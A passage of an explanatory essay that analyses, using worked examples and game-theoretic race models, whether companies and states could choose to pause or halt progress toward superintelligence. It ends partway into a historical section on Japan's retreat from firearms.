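# Whether a greedy, short-termist society would ever choose to halt or reverse technological progress toward superintelligence

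## The claim that a greedy, short-sighted society will not stop

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all economically relevant domains. Several companies are trying to build one, and some of their leaders have warned that it could threaten humanity's existence. In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Sharpe (2025) asks why, if the danger is that large, we don't choose not to build it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the smartest people at nearly everything. A common answer is that nobody can make that choice. On this view, societies take whatever option looks best at each step, so they almost never give up a technology that works, and they will not give up AI before it reaches superintelligence.

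Definitions of superintelligence vary a little. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, defines it as a system that can quickly learn to far outperform an intelligent person at nearly all intellectual tasks. He excludes tasks where "better" has no clear meaning, and tasks like noughts and crosses, where people already play about as well as possible.

Whether the claim holds depends on what counts as "stopping". A pause is a temporary stop to advancing AI capabilities, by one developer or by all. A moratorium is a stop that the parties agree on or that law imposes, and it lasts until stated conditions are met. Pacing lets capabilities keep growing, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. A moratorium that lasted as long as the danger would refute the claim. Pacing or a pause of a few months would not, because both still lead to superintelligence.

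### The argument step by step

The term "greedy" here comes from computer science. A greedy algorithm builds a solution one step at a time, taking the option with the best immediate result at each step without planning ahead. Suppose the task is to make 6 from coins worth 1, 3 and 4, using as few coins as possible. The algorithm takes the 4 first, because it is the largest coin that fits, and then needs two 1s. That makes three coins, when two 3s would have been enough. With dollar or euro coins, the same rule always finds the smallest number of coins, so a greedy choice is often sensible. It fails when the option that looks best early on leads away from the best final result.

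Applied to a dangerous technology, the argument has three premises:

1. Each step pays whoever takes it, and pays now.
2. The danger lies in later steps, or falls mostly on other people.
3. Nobody who chooses today can bind those who choose later.

If all three hold, someone has a good reason to take each step, and the society reaches the dangerous one without ever deciding to.

The first premise fits AI well. Developers can sell each new frontier model (one of the most capable at the time), and the income helps pay for the compute, meaning chips and computing time, needed to build the next. The second premise is harder to judge. Once AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same (recursive self-improvement), the gap between a profitable step and a ruinous one may become very small. Ruin here includes loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI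 system.

The third premise matters more than it seems to. A society that wants to stay stopped has to refuse every time the question of going ahead comes up, because agreeing once is enough to end the halt. If the question comes up ten times, and each time there is an independent 90% chance of refusal, the chance of refusing all ten times is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%.

### A worked example

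Suppose a developer gains 10 from each step and, for now, nobody else gains anything. The first step adds a 0.1% chance of ruin, and the added chance doubles with each further step. If ruin happened, the developer would lose 500, and everyone together, including the developer, would lose 10,000.

| Step | Added chance of ruin | Gain | Expected cost to the developer | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
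| 1 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 10 | 2 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.8% | 10 | 4 | 80 |
| 5 | 1.6% | 10 | 8 | 160 |
| 6 | 3.2% | 10 | 16 | 320 |

The developer takes five steps and refuses the sixth, where an expected loss of 16 outweighs the gain of 10. For everyone together, the first step breaks even and each later step is a loss. When the developer stops, the cumulative risk of ruin is about 3.1%, and the developer is ahead by roughly 35 while everyone together is behind by roughly 260.

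The greedy developer in this example does stop, though too late, so greed alone does not imply that nobody ever will. That conclusion needs a further assumption, and the presence of a rival is enough. Suppose a competitor will take step six anyway, so that joining in adds only 0.8 percentage points to the risk. The developer then goes ahead, because joining brings an expected loss of 4 against a gain of 10.

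The example is generous in assuming that the developer knows the odds. If the developer believed that the risk at step six was still 1.6%, it would take that step even without a rival.

### Three causes, three remedies

People who call a society greedy in this sense usually mean three different failings, and fixing one may not help with the others.

Short-termism means giving later gains and losses much less weight than present ones. If ruin would arrive thirty years after the step that causes it, and the developer discounts future losses at 5% a year, the loss of 500 counts as only about 116 today. The developer then carries on through step seven, by which point the cumulative risk is about 12%. Harm that people can see now, such as an accident or a convincing demonstration, helps because it moves the loss into the period that decision-makers care about.

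An external cost is the harm a decision does to people other than the one who makes it. In the example, it is the difference between 500 and 10,000. The standard remedies are liability, taxes and rules, which make the decision-maker bear the whole loss. A developer facing the full 10,000 would refuse step two. But after a catastrophe there may be no court to sue in and no company left to pay, so the charge has to come beforehand.

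In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an act that saves each person who does it some fraction of a year's income but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt that half.

Matthew Barnett, commenting on Sharpe's essay, denies that AI developers face this sort of problem. He argues that a system that destroys the world would also kill the engineers and investors behind it, while the benefits of a good one, such as higher incomes and earlier medical advances, would spread far beyond the company that built it. A company weighing its own interests therefore already considers much of what matters to society. He sees the apparent race as a disagreement over how risky AI is and how much growth is worth.

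Barnett is right that the developer is in danger too, and the 500 in the example represents that danger, but it is only 5% of the total. A person who risks his own life along with everyone else's still gives most weight to his own, unless he is unusually altruistic. Barnett's point about benefits is a stronger objection. If each step also brought 90 to the rest of the world, everyone together would want the first four steps, and the developer would take only one step too many.

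Pueyo's *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) is a thought experiment about superintelligence emerging in an economy under neoliberal policies. It concludes that pursuing efficiency and growth for their own sake raises the risk of extremely bad outcomes. Pueyo also sees a way out. Machines would outperform economic elites at their own jobs, so the elites have little reason to think themselves safe, and that might weaken the vested interests that block change. But the elites would have to believe this while they still had the power to act.

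The remaining cause is rivalry. In a race, each developer goes faster because it expects its rivals to. To illustrate this, Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years of study to settle the matter. They would presumably have wanted humanity to wait, but they might still have gone ahead for fear that a 1% risk would not deter Hitler.

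Rivals can restrain each other by agreement, and a domestic tax is a poor substitute when the rival is abroad. In the example, neither competitor would take step six alone, so both would hold back if each made a believable promise not to take it. Carl Shulman, in a reply under Sharpe's essay, argues that the US and Chinese governments could each stop their own companies from building AI that might overthrow them, if they took the risk seriously. He adds that they would need to be far more convinced of the danger to act if they faced a foreign competitor.

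### Where the idea comes from

The suspicion that technology cannot be stopped is much older than AI. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, credits Karl Marx with starting the modern debate on technological determinism by remarking that the hand-mill gives you a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill one of industrial capitalists. Determinism can mean that technology shapes society, which few people would deny entirely. It can also mean that technology develops by its own logic, whatever society wants, and only this stronger thesis implies that society cannot stop it.

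The French sociologist Jacques Ellul defended something close to the stronger thesis in a 1954 book, published in English as *The Technological Society*. He argued that when one method is measurably more efficient than the rest, people no longer really choose. In "Do Machines Make History?" (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner asked whether anyone could explain why technology evolves in the sequence it does. The argument from greed supplies a possible mechanism, in which technology advances without a will of its own because the people at each step keep making the same choice for ordinary reasons.

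"For progress there is no cure," the mathematician John von Neumann wrote a year after Ellul's book, in an essay that Nielsen quotes at length. The only safeguard he saw was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions." This comes close to recommending stepwise choice as a policy, which is good advice as long as people can undo a bad step.

In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay on the dangers of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. He proposed "relinquishment", or limiting development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. According to a news report on the website of IATP, a trade-policy institute, he cited the US government's decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied within months in *Promise and Peril* (2000),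 arguing that these developments were inevitable and that the realistic course was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

The most exact version of the inevitability claim is the technological completion conjecture in Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009). According to the conjecture, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases. On this view, blocking one line of research only delays the result, because general progress eventually opens another route or makes the blocked one so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom writes that the conjecture could be false if a capability is physically possible but too difficult to reach however long people try, or if people could develop it but never do, even while other research continues.

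The conjecture sets no date, so it is consistent with a moratorium lasting three centuries. It also concerns obtaining capabilities, and Bostrom points out that people need not use the capabilities they obtain. Someone can therefore accept the conjecture in full and still believe that a society could stop before superintelligence for long enough to matter.

Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch" gave the rivalry side of the argument a popular form. Moloch is his name for competition in which anyone who sacrifices some other value to get ahead prospers, until everyone has made the sacrifice and nobody is ahead. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that this pessimism appears to depend on people being 100% selfish, and that 95% selfishness would be enough to change the outcome. The worked example partly supports this reply. A developer that gave other people's losses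 a twentieth of their full weight would count ruin as a loss of 975 instead of 500, and would refuse step five as well as step six. But with the rival present, joining at step six would mean a loss of 7.8 against a gain of 10, so the developer would still go ahead.

In later work, Bostrom calls the present world order the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from carrying out illegal acts. There is also no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, least of all where vital security interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. The greedy argument depends mostly on the lack of global coordination, because without coordination a decision to stop does not bind those who choose later.

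Bostrom still sees a place for restraint. He considers giving up technology in general unrealistic, and says it would sacrifice so much that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he thinks it can make sense to give up a particularly dangerous line of work, such as laser separation of uranium isotopes, which could make bomb material easier to produce. He also favours slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, which would be worth doing even if every technology were bound to arrive eventually.

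Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but that influential people's belief that it does has real consequences. In the worked example, one such consequence is that a developer who is sure somebody else will take step six counts only the extra 0.8 points of risk, whether or not anyone else would take it.

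### The case that societies do hold back

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks this view exaggerates the strength of economic forces. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists technologies that she guesses have substantial value but that people have held back over safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, human cloning, geoengineering and much medical research. She notes that US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

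The vaccine case is an odd counterexample because the ban may well have been the greedy choice for the people who made it. Patients lost the benefit, while a regulator who approved a harmful trial could expect the blame. This suggests a modest amendment to the claim, that a short-sighted society can stop a technology if those with the power to refuse it do not share in the gains.

Grace also points to valuable opportunities that people did not pursue. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but no one made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. This counts against the idea that the profit motive ensures every useful invention gets developed. It is less relevant to AI, which many people are already trying to develop.

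Grace's argument about coordination is stronger. She observes that people tend to picture either a world treaty or no coordination at all, yet the whole world coordinates on not eating sand, because hardly anyone would gain by eating it. If AI really were likely to kill its makers, good information might achieve much of what a treaty would. Countries have also arrived at similar limits on altering human genes without any explicit agreement. She suspects that people habitually treat any pressure, however small, as irresistible, and so count a temporary delay as no delay. She concludes that slowing AI is probably a good idea and certainly worth thinking about.

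Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has searched for cases more systematically. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes how England went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, and how Edward Teller proposed a ten-gigaton bomb that nobody built. In the early 1990s the US military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more applied computing. Maas has listed about 160 candidate cases, many of which he says need much more analysis.

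He also explains why the list may be too short, which would make restraint look rarer than it was. People remember new weapons and failed treaties, while abandoned designs end up in footnotes or leave no record at all. When a record does survive, later readers tend to assume that the design would never have worked and that its backers knew it.

This selection problem is real, but searching for restraint can create the opposite bias, because projects that failed over cost, weak engineering or office politics are easily mistaken for examples of caution. Maas attributes the decline of the electric car after the 1900s partly to a feeling that petrol engines were more masculine, but poor batteries seem at least as likely a reason. A list of 160 cases also does not give a rate, because nobody has counted the technologies that people could have stopped and did not. Maas himself attributes only a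 few of the decisions to concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure.

He is cautious about AI too. Past technologies were easier to drop when development was long and uncertain and produced nothing to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the idea. These conditions are weak or missing for AI, according to Verfassungsblog. The lack of anything to sell matters most here, because it means many of the abandoned technologies never met the first premise of the greedy argument.

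### What would count as evidence against the claim

A long list of abandoned projects therefore does little to settle whether the claim is true. A case tests the claim only if the people who gave up the technology believed that it worked, expected to gain from it, and had no cheap substitute. The harm they feared must also have been mostly in the future or mostly to other people. A government that acts after its own citizens have started dying is in the position of the developer at step six, and greedy choice predicts that it will stop.

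The third premise needs a different test, which is how long a decision to stop lasts. A decision that lasted only as long as the leader who made it would show only that one person could refuse. If successors kept to it when they were free to reverse it and rivals were free to profit, that would count heavily against the premise. One such case would refute "never", but refuting "almost never" would take a fair number of cases, drawn from a list compiled by someone who didn't know how they turned out.

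For AI in particular, the strongest evidence against this claim would be a company or government giving up a profitable next step while a competitor was ready to take it, and keeping to that decision under new leaders.

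## When two rivals would each choose to pause

In the worked example, a developer that would refuse step six on its own takes it if a rival is certain to take it. Whether two such rivals can both hold back depends on the game they are playing, which differs between steps five and six.

Suppose the developer and an identical rival both face step five. The added chance of ruin is 1.6% if only one of them takes the step and 2.4% if both do. As before, each gains 10 by going ahead and loses 500 if ruin happens. Each cell gives the developer's expected payoff first and the rival's second.

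| Step five | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 0, 0 | −8, 2 |
| Developer goes ahead | 2, −8 | −2, −2 |

Going ahead brings the developer 2 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −2 instead of −8 if the rival also goes ahead. Going ahead is therefore the developer's best choice whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma: both go ahead and end up with −2 each, although each would have had 0 if both had held back.

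At step six, one taker adds a 3.2% chance of ruin and two add 4%.

| Step six | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 0, 0 | −16, −6 |
| Developer goes ahead | −6, −16 | −10, −10 |

If the rival goes ahead, the developer still does better by going ahead too. But if the rival holds back, going ahead now loses 6, so the developer would rather hold back too. This is a trust game, which some writers call a stag hunt or a coordination game. It has two equilibria, meaning outcomes where neither party gains by changing only its own choice. In one, both hold back, and in the other, both go ahead. With these numbers, the developer should hold back if it thinks the rival is at least 50% likely to do the same.

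A promise to hold back achieves little in the prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by breaking it. The trust game's table differs only in the size of the risk, but there each side wants to keep its promise as long as it expects the other to.

### The first model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave the first formal model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A working AI is worth 1 to its makers and 1 − e to everyone else, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to all.

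When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in races the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n when there are n teams. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With μ = 2 and the maximum enmity of 1, two teams take no risk, while five teams produce a 60% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity among the five lowers that chance to 20%.

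So even in the first race model, selfish, hostile teams choose complete safety in one case. Oddly, more information can make disaster more likely. With two teams, μ = 2 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is zero when no team knows any team's capability, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when every team knows all of them. A team that learns it is behind, or only just ahead, has more reason to take risks.

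The teams cannot decline to build, however. Somebody always finishes, so the model can show rivals being careful but cannot show them stopping.

### Which game is the AI race?

Many people who think a halt is impossible have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms-control equilibrium around superintelligence looked extremely unstable because a country could break out of it too easily. Hunter Ash argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%, since a rival that builds the system in secret and succeeds has won.

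The post's reply is a short calculation. Suppose winning is worth W, ruin is a loss of D, and nothing changes if nobody builds. If q is the chance that the builder loses control, building alone has an expected value of (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative when q exceeds W/(W + D). If ruin is as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 50%, close to Ash's figure. If ruin is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and at 99 times it is 1%. Above the threshold, the race is a trust game. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more.

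That formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose the race. This affects how much a side would lose by wrongly trusting its rival, and Aschenbrenner's worry still has force here because, in a trust game, fear of a breakout is enough to cause one. A commenter under the post argued that building superintelligence quickly could let an individual leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age, so the prize might be much larger than a ratio of nine allows. That seems right for anyone who believes it, and it would push the threshold back up.

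Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, classify the race between states the same way. They argue that a race looks attractive if the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and governments put survival first, but that these same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous, so the two sides face a trust problem. Company leaders' stated preferences fit this. According to Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

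The trust game can easily turn back into a race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the US research institute RAND, models two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. Suppose finishing first is worth 10 and finishing second is worth 2, and a country with a normal programme has a 25% chance of beating an accelerating rival. Accelerating when the rival does not then raises a country's expected prize by 2. If either country accelerates, both suffer the same loss from the extra danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if that loss is below 2 and a trust game if it is above 2.

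Abraham and colleagues then let the countries earn money before AGI arrives. With the shared cost at 4, comfortably inside the trust game, and a 10% chance of AGI arriving in each round, a country accelerates even when its rival is careful if doing so earns it more than about 0.22 extra per round. The first premise of the greedy argument is that each step pays now, and here a small payment is enough. The countries can still cooperate if each threatens to accelerate for good once the other does, but the threat works only if they can see each other cheat.

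### Four worlds for two states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built their model to answer the objection that a moratorium on superintelligence goes against each state's self-interest. Two of the authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for such a moratorium. The game has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each makes a single choice. It can race at a safety level of 0.85, which means a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pause at a safety level of 1. Four quantities decide what it does:

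- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead in compute, research and resources. It is 0 when the states are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, uses the value of a safe win as its unit, so C = 2 means that catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good.
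- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how reliably the state with the greater capability wins.

Each state gets 1 for a safe win, 1 − W for a safe loss, and −C if there is a catastrophe. If both race or both pause, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). If only one races, its chance of winning rises.

Comparing expected payoffs gives two thresholds for each state. Let Q be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, let s be the safety level of a racer, and let b = (1 − s)/σ. The state pauses in reply to a pause if

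C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−b)) × Q − 1,

and it pauses even against a racing rival if

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (exp(b) − 1) × Q − 1.

In a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with σ = 0.1 and s = 0.85, b is 1.5. When the two states are level, Q is 0.5, so the first threshold is 0.777/0.15 × 0.5 − 1, or 1.59, and the second is 8.86. A lead of 0.2 cuts the frontrunner's chance of losing to 12% and raises the laggard's to 88%.

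| State | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either state, when level | C of 1.59 or more | C of 8.86 or more |
| Frontrunner with a lead of 0.2 | any C | C of 1.35 or more |
| Laggard, 0.2 behind | C of 3.56 or more | C of 16.4 or more |

These thresholds separate the four worlds that Roussel and colleagues name. When the states are level, both race if C is below 1.59 (Preemption). Between 1.59 and 8.86, each pauses if it expects the other to (Trust). Above 8.86, each pauses whatever the other does (Safe Harmony). In the fourth world, Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because cutting corners is its only real chance. The states are in Subversion when, for example, the lead is 0.2 and C is 2.

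A lead can also make a pause easier. At C = 4, evenly matched states still have to trust each other to pause. With a lead of 0.2, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard's best reply is to pause too, so neither has to trust the other. Whether a lead helps therefore depends on how much both sides fear losing control.

How much level states must trust each other varies a lot within the Trust world. At C = 2, each state gets 0.50 if both pause and 0.125 if both race. If only one pauses, it gets −0.06 and the one that races gets 0.45. A state should therefore pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will pause too. At C = 5, it needs to be only 20% sure.

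Lowering the stakes also makes pausing easier. Setting W to 0.7 lowers the 1.59 to 0.81, and setting σ to 0.2 lowers it to 0.76. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but one state always wins in their formulas, so σ measures doubt about which state will win.

They present the possibility that ruin outweighs the prize as a departure from the 2013 model. But only differences between outcomes matter in these calculations, so W and C affect the thresholds only through the ratio W/(1 + C), which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. Fearing ruin more therefore has exactly the same effect on the thresholds as hating the rival less.

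A bigger difficulty is the meaning of "pause". When both states pause in this model, one still wins the race and builds superintelligence with no risk of catastrophe. This is closer to perfectly safe pacing than to a moratorium. If a mutual pause instead meant that nobody built superintelligence, a state that broke the pause would be certain to win, and its expected payoff would be 0.85 − 0.15C. If a world without superintelligence is worth half as much as winning, the state prefers to keep the pause only once C reaches 2.33. If that world is worth no more than losing, C has to reach 5.67. Both rivals could still choose a true halt, but C would have to be higher than the model's threshold of 1.59.

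### Two firms and a safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models the race as it unfolds over time instead of as a single choice between racing and pausing. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a disaster that would end their profits for good, and the yearly risk (the hazard) can grow with the firm's distance above the threshold. Because the risk comes from the capability already reached, a firm that pauses above the threshold stays in danger until the threshold catches up.

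A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. If both race, profits grow at α − β a year. If both pace along the threshold, they grow at g(α − β). Let r be the discount rate, and suppose for now that the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ. Starting from the threshold, and for each unit of current profit, the two futures are worth

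- pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))
- racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth at least as much when its denominator is no larger, so r − g(α − β) ≤ r − (α − β) + λ, which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by slowing from full speed to g. If the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same. With α − β = 0.10 a year and g = 0.5, the boundary is 5% a year. The firms still prefer to race when the hazard is just below this boundary, which means accepting about a 39% chance of disaster within ten years.

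The inequality compares what the firms get when they act together, but it also gives the level above which pacing can be an equilibrium. A firm that races alone from the threshold sets the frontier itself, so it faces the same hazard as if both raced and earns at least as much. So below 5%, no response from its rival can make breaking away unprofitable.

Racing stops being an equilibrium only at a higher boundary, (1 − g)α. If its rival always races, a firm that slows down does not hold the rival back and gives up growth at the full rate α in its own capability. With α = 0.30 and β = 0.20, this boundary is 15% a year.

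| Effective hazard | Range in the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | under 5% a year | racing only |
| Between the two boundaries | 5% to 15% a year | racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | over 15% a year | pacing, but not racing |

The middle region works like a trust game. In the lowest region, both firms prefer the race, so it is not a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement between them would be useless there, but a remedy for external costs might work.

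Even in the upper two regions, whether the firms pace depends on where they start. Suppose the numbers are the same, with a hazard of 8% and a discount rate of 15%, and the two firms are level but already above the threshold. They will pause to let safety catch up if that takes no more than about 2.3 years. If it would take longer, they lose more by waiting than they gain, so they race permanently. If a society starts to care about safety late, its firms may therefore no longer want to pause.

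Hidden models make pacing harder still. AI companies use new systems internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between building a model and revealing it. During the lag, a firm can race unseen and build a lead equal to (1 − g) times the lag. Its rival may race in response, but the firm that cheated keeps its lead. Pacing in the middle region therefore lasts only if the lag is short enough. In the running example, the longest tolerable lag is about three years at a hazard of 8%, one year at 6% and six months at 5.5%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests frontier models, track their internal progress.

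This is consistent with the 2013 finding that information makes races more dangerous, because the teams in that model choose their safety level only once. News about a rival can only tempt them to gamble, whereas firms that move repeatedly can use it to punish cheating.

### What happens when the assumptions change

#### More than two players

Real races have more than two players, and additional players usually make things worse. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. They also find that splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts money from safety to speed.

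In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, the number of firms matters much less as long as each firm sees at once when another stops, and stopping is permanent. Once the hazard is high enough that the last firm still racing would stop, every firm can work out that the others will follow if it stops first. Fudenberg and Koh show that this reasoning can fail when two firms learn of each other's stops only after a delay and each suspects the other of being a type that never stops. With low trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. With middling trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria, and with high trust two rational firms almost always stop. Faster detection can even hurt at middling trust, because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

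#### Known risk and the 15% figure

All the players in these models know the risk and agree on it. Real players do not, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to work out the odds. Disagreement alone can start a race. A rival who thinks the risk at step six is half what the developer thinks it is will go ahead whatever the developer does, and the developer, knowing this, will go ahead too.

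Roussel and colleagues take their 15% from surveys of experts, but none of the surveys produced that number. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed AI researchers in 2023 and found a median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Between 41% and 51% of respondents put it above 10%. For one of the questions, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, because a minority with very high estimates raises the average. The other source, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), reported a chance of about one in three that the outcome would be "bad" or "extremely bad", which covers much more than losing control. A 2026 panel described in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* used an even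 broader definition, counting losses above $100 billion as a catastrophe.

The surveys also covered the risk from AI in general, while the model should include only the extra risk from racing. If some risk remained during a pause, pausing would be worth less than the model implies.

The 15% risk figure also sets how much speed a racer gains. A higher risk therefore makes it easier for the rivals to stop together but much harder for either to stop alone, at least if speed rises with risk at the rate the model assumes. For level states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a risk of 5% means that each pauses in reply to a pause once C reaches 2.93, and pauses alone once C reaches 5.16. At a risk of 30%, those thresholds are 0.58 and 21.3.

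#### Selfishness

Assuming that firms care only about profit probably makes pausing look harder than it is. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a disaster costs a firm only its future income, although a real disaster might also kill the people who run the firm. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about harm to society would pace their development more readily.

Roussel and colleagues assume that each state acts as one player looking after its own survival and position, which may be too generous. They admit that smaller strategic games take place within governments. A US administration facing an election within four years may choose what helps it win, even if the country as a whole would gain by waiting. A model with one player per country leaves out this behavior, which is the short-termism in the original claim.

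#### Careful calculation

People may not calculate like this. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants in a race lasting at least five rounds. A Safe choice moved a player 1 step forward and an Unsafe choice 1.5, but each Unsafe choice raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

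Players chose Unsafe about as often at 60% as at 90%. Their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices, but their opponent's last move did, as players tended to follow an Unsafe choice with one of their own. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks. These last two findings come from unplanned analyses. The setback also hit only the player who took the risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about shared catastrophe. Still, the results are a problem for any argument that rivals will pause once C passes 1.59. If people mostly copy their opponent, a visible first move may matter more than a better estimate of the danger.

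### Whether selfish actors can stop

The models show that selfish actors can sometimes stop. The greedy argument assumes that today's decision-makers cannot bind later ones. In an equilibrium where everyone holds back, they don't need to, because each later decision-maker also does better by holding back, as long as the payoffs and expectations stay the same. A new competitor, or a successor who thinks the danger is exaggerated, can change them. Rivals also need to be able to check on each other, and their ability to do so affects how long any agreement would stay enforceable.

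Whether governments and companies fear ruin enough to pause is an empirical question. Roussel and colleagues cite polls and official statements to argue that the perceived harm is rising, but they concede that there is little room for a moratorium now. Root (2026) models the US and China in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and similarly finds that risks that build up over time could create the conditions for cooperation.

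Pacing is also a weaker result than stopping, because it still leads to superintelligence. If safety research made almost no progress, g would be close to zero and pacing would amount to a halt. In the running example, such a halt becomes possible at a hazard of 10% a year instead of 5%, and racing remains an equilibrium up to 30%.

Impatience matters less than the original claim suggests. When the hazard above the safety threshold is constant, the discount rate cancels out of both boundaries, so even very impatient firms can pace. When the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, impatience favours racing, because the worst of the danger comes later. However impatient they are, these firms work out where each path leads before they choose, whereas a greedy firm considers only the next step. Just above the threshold, where the hazard may still be tiny, that step looks worth taking.

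## Japan's retreat from firearms after 1600

Japan is the best-known case of a society giving up a technology that worked. Guns helped decide its civil wars in the late sixteenth century, then almost disappeared from combat for more than 200 years. If the rulers who caused this acted against their own immediate interests, the case is a serious counterexample to the greedy argument.

In the traditional story, Portuguese travellers landed on the island of Tanegashima in 1543 with two matchlocks, guns in which a burning cord ignites the powder. The local lord bought both and had smiths copy them. Japan was in civil war, so the weapon spread fast. Watt (1979) writes in *A Giant Step Back* that one side in a battle of 1575 fielded 10,000 gunners, and that twenty years later the Japanese could land 40,000 in Korea.

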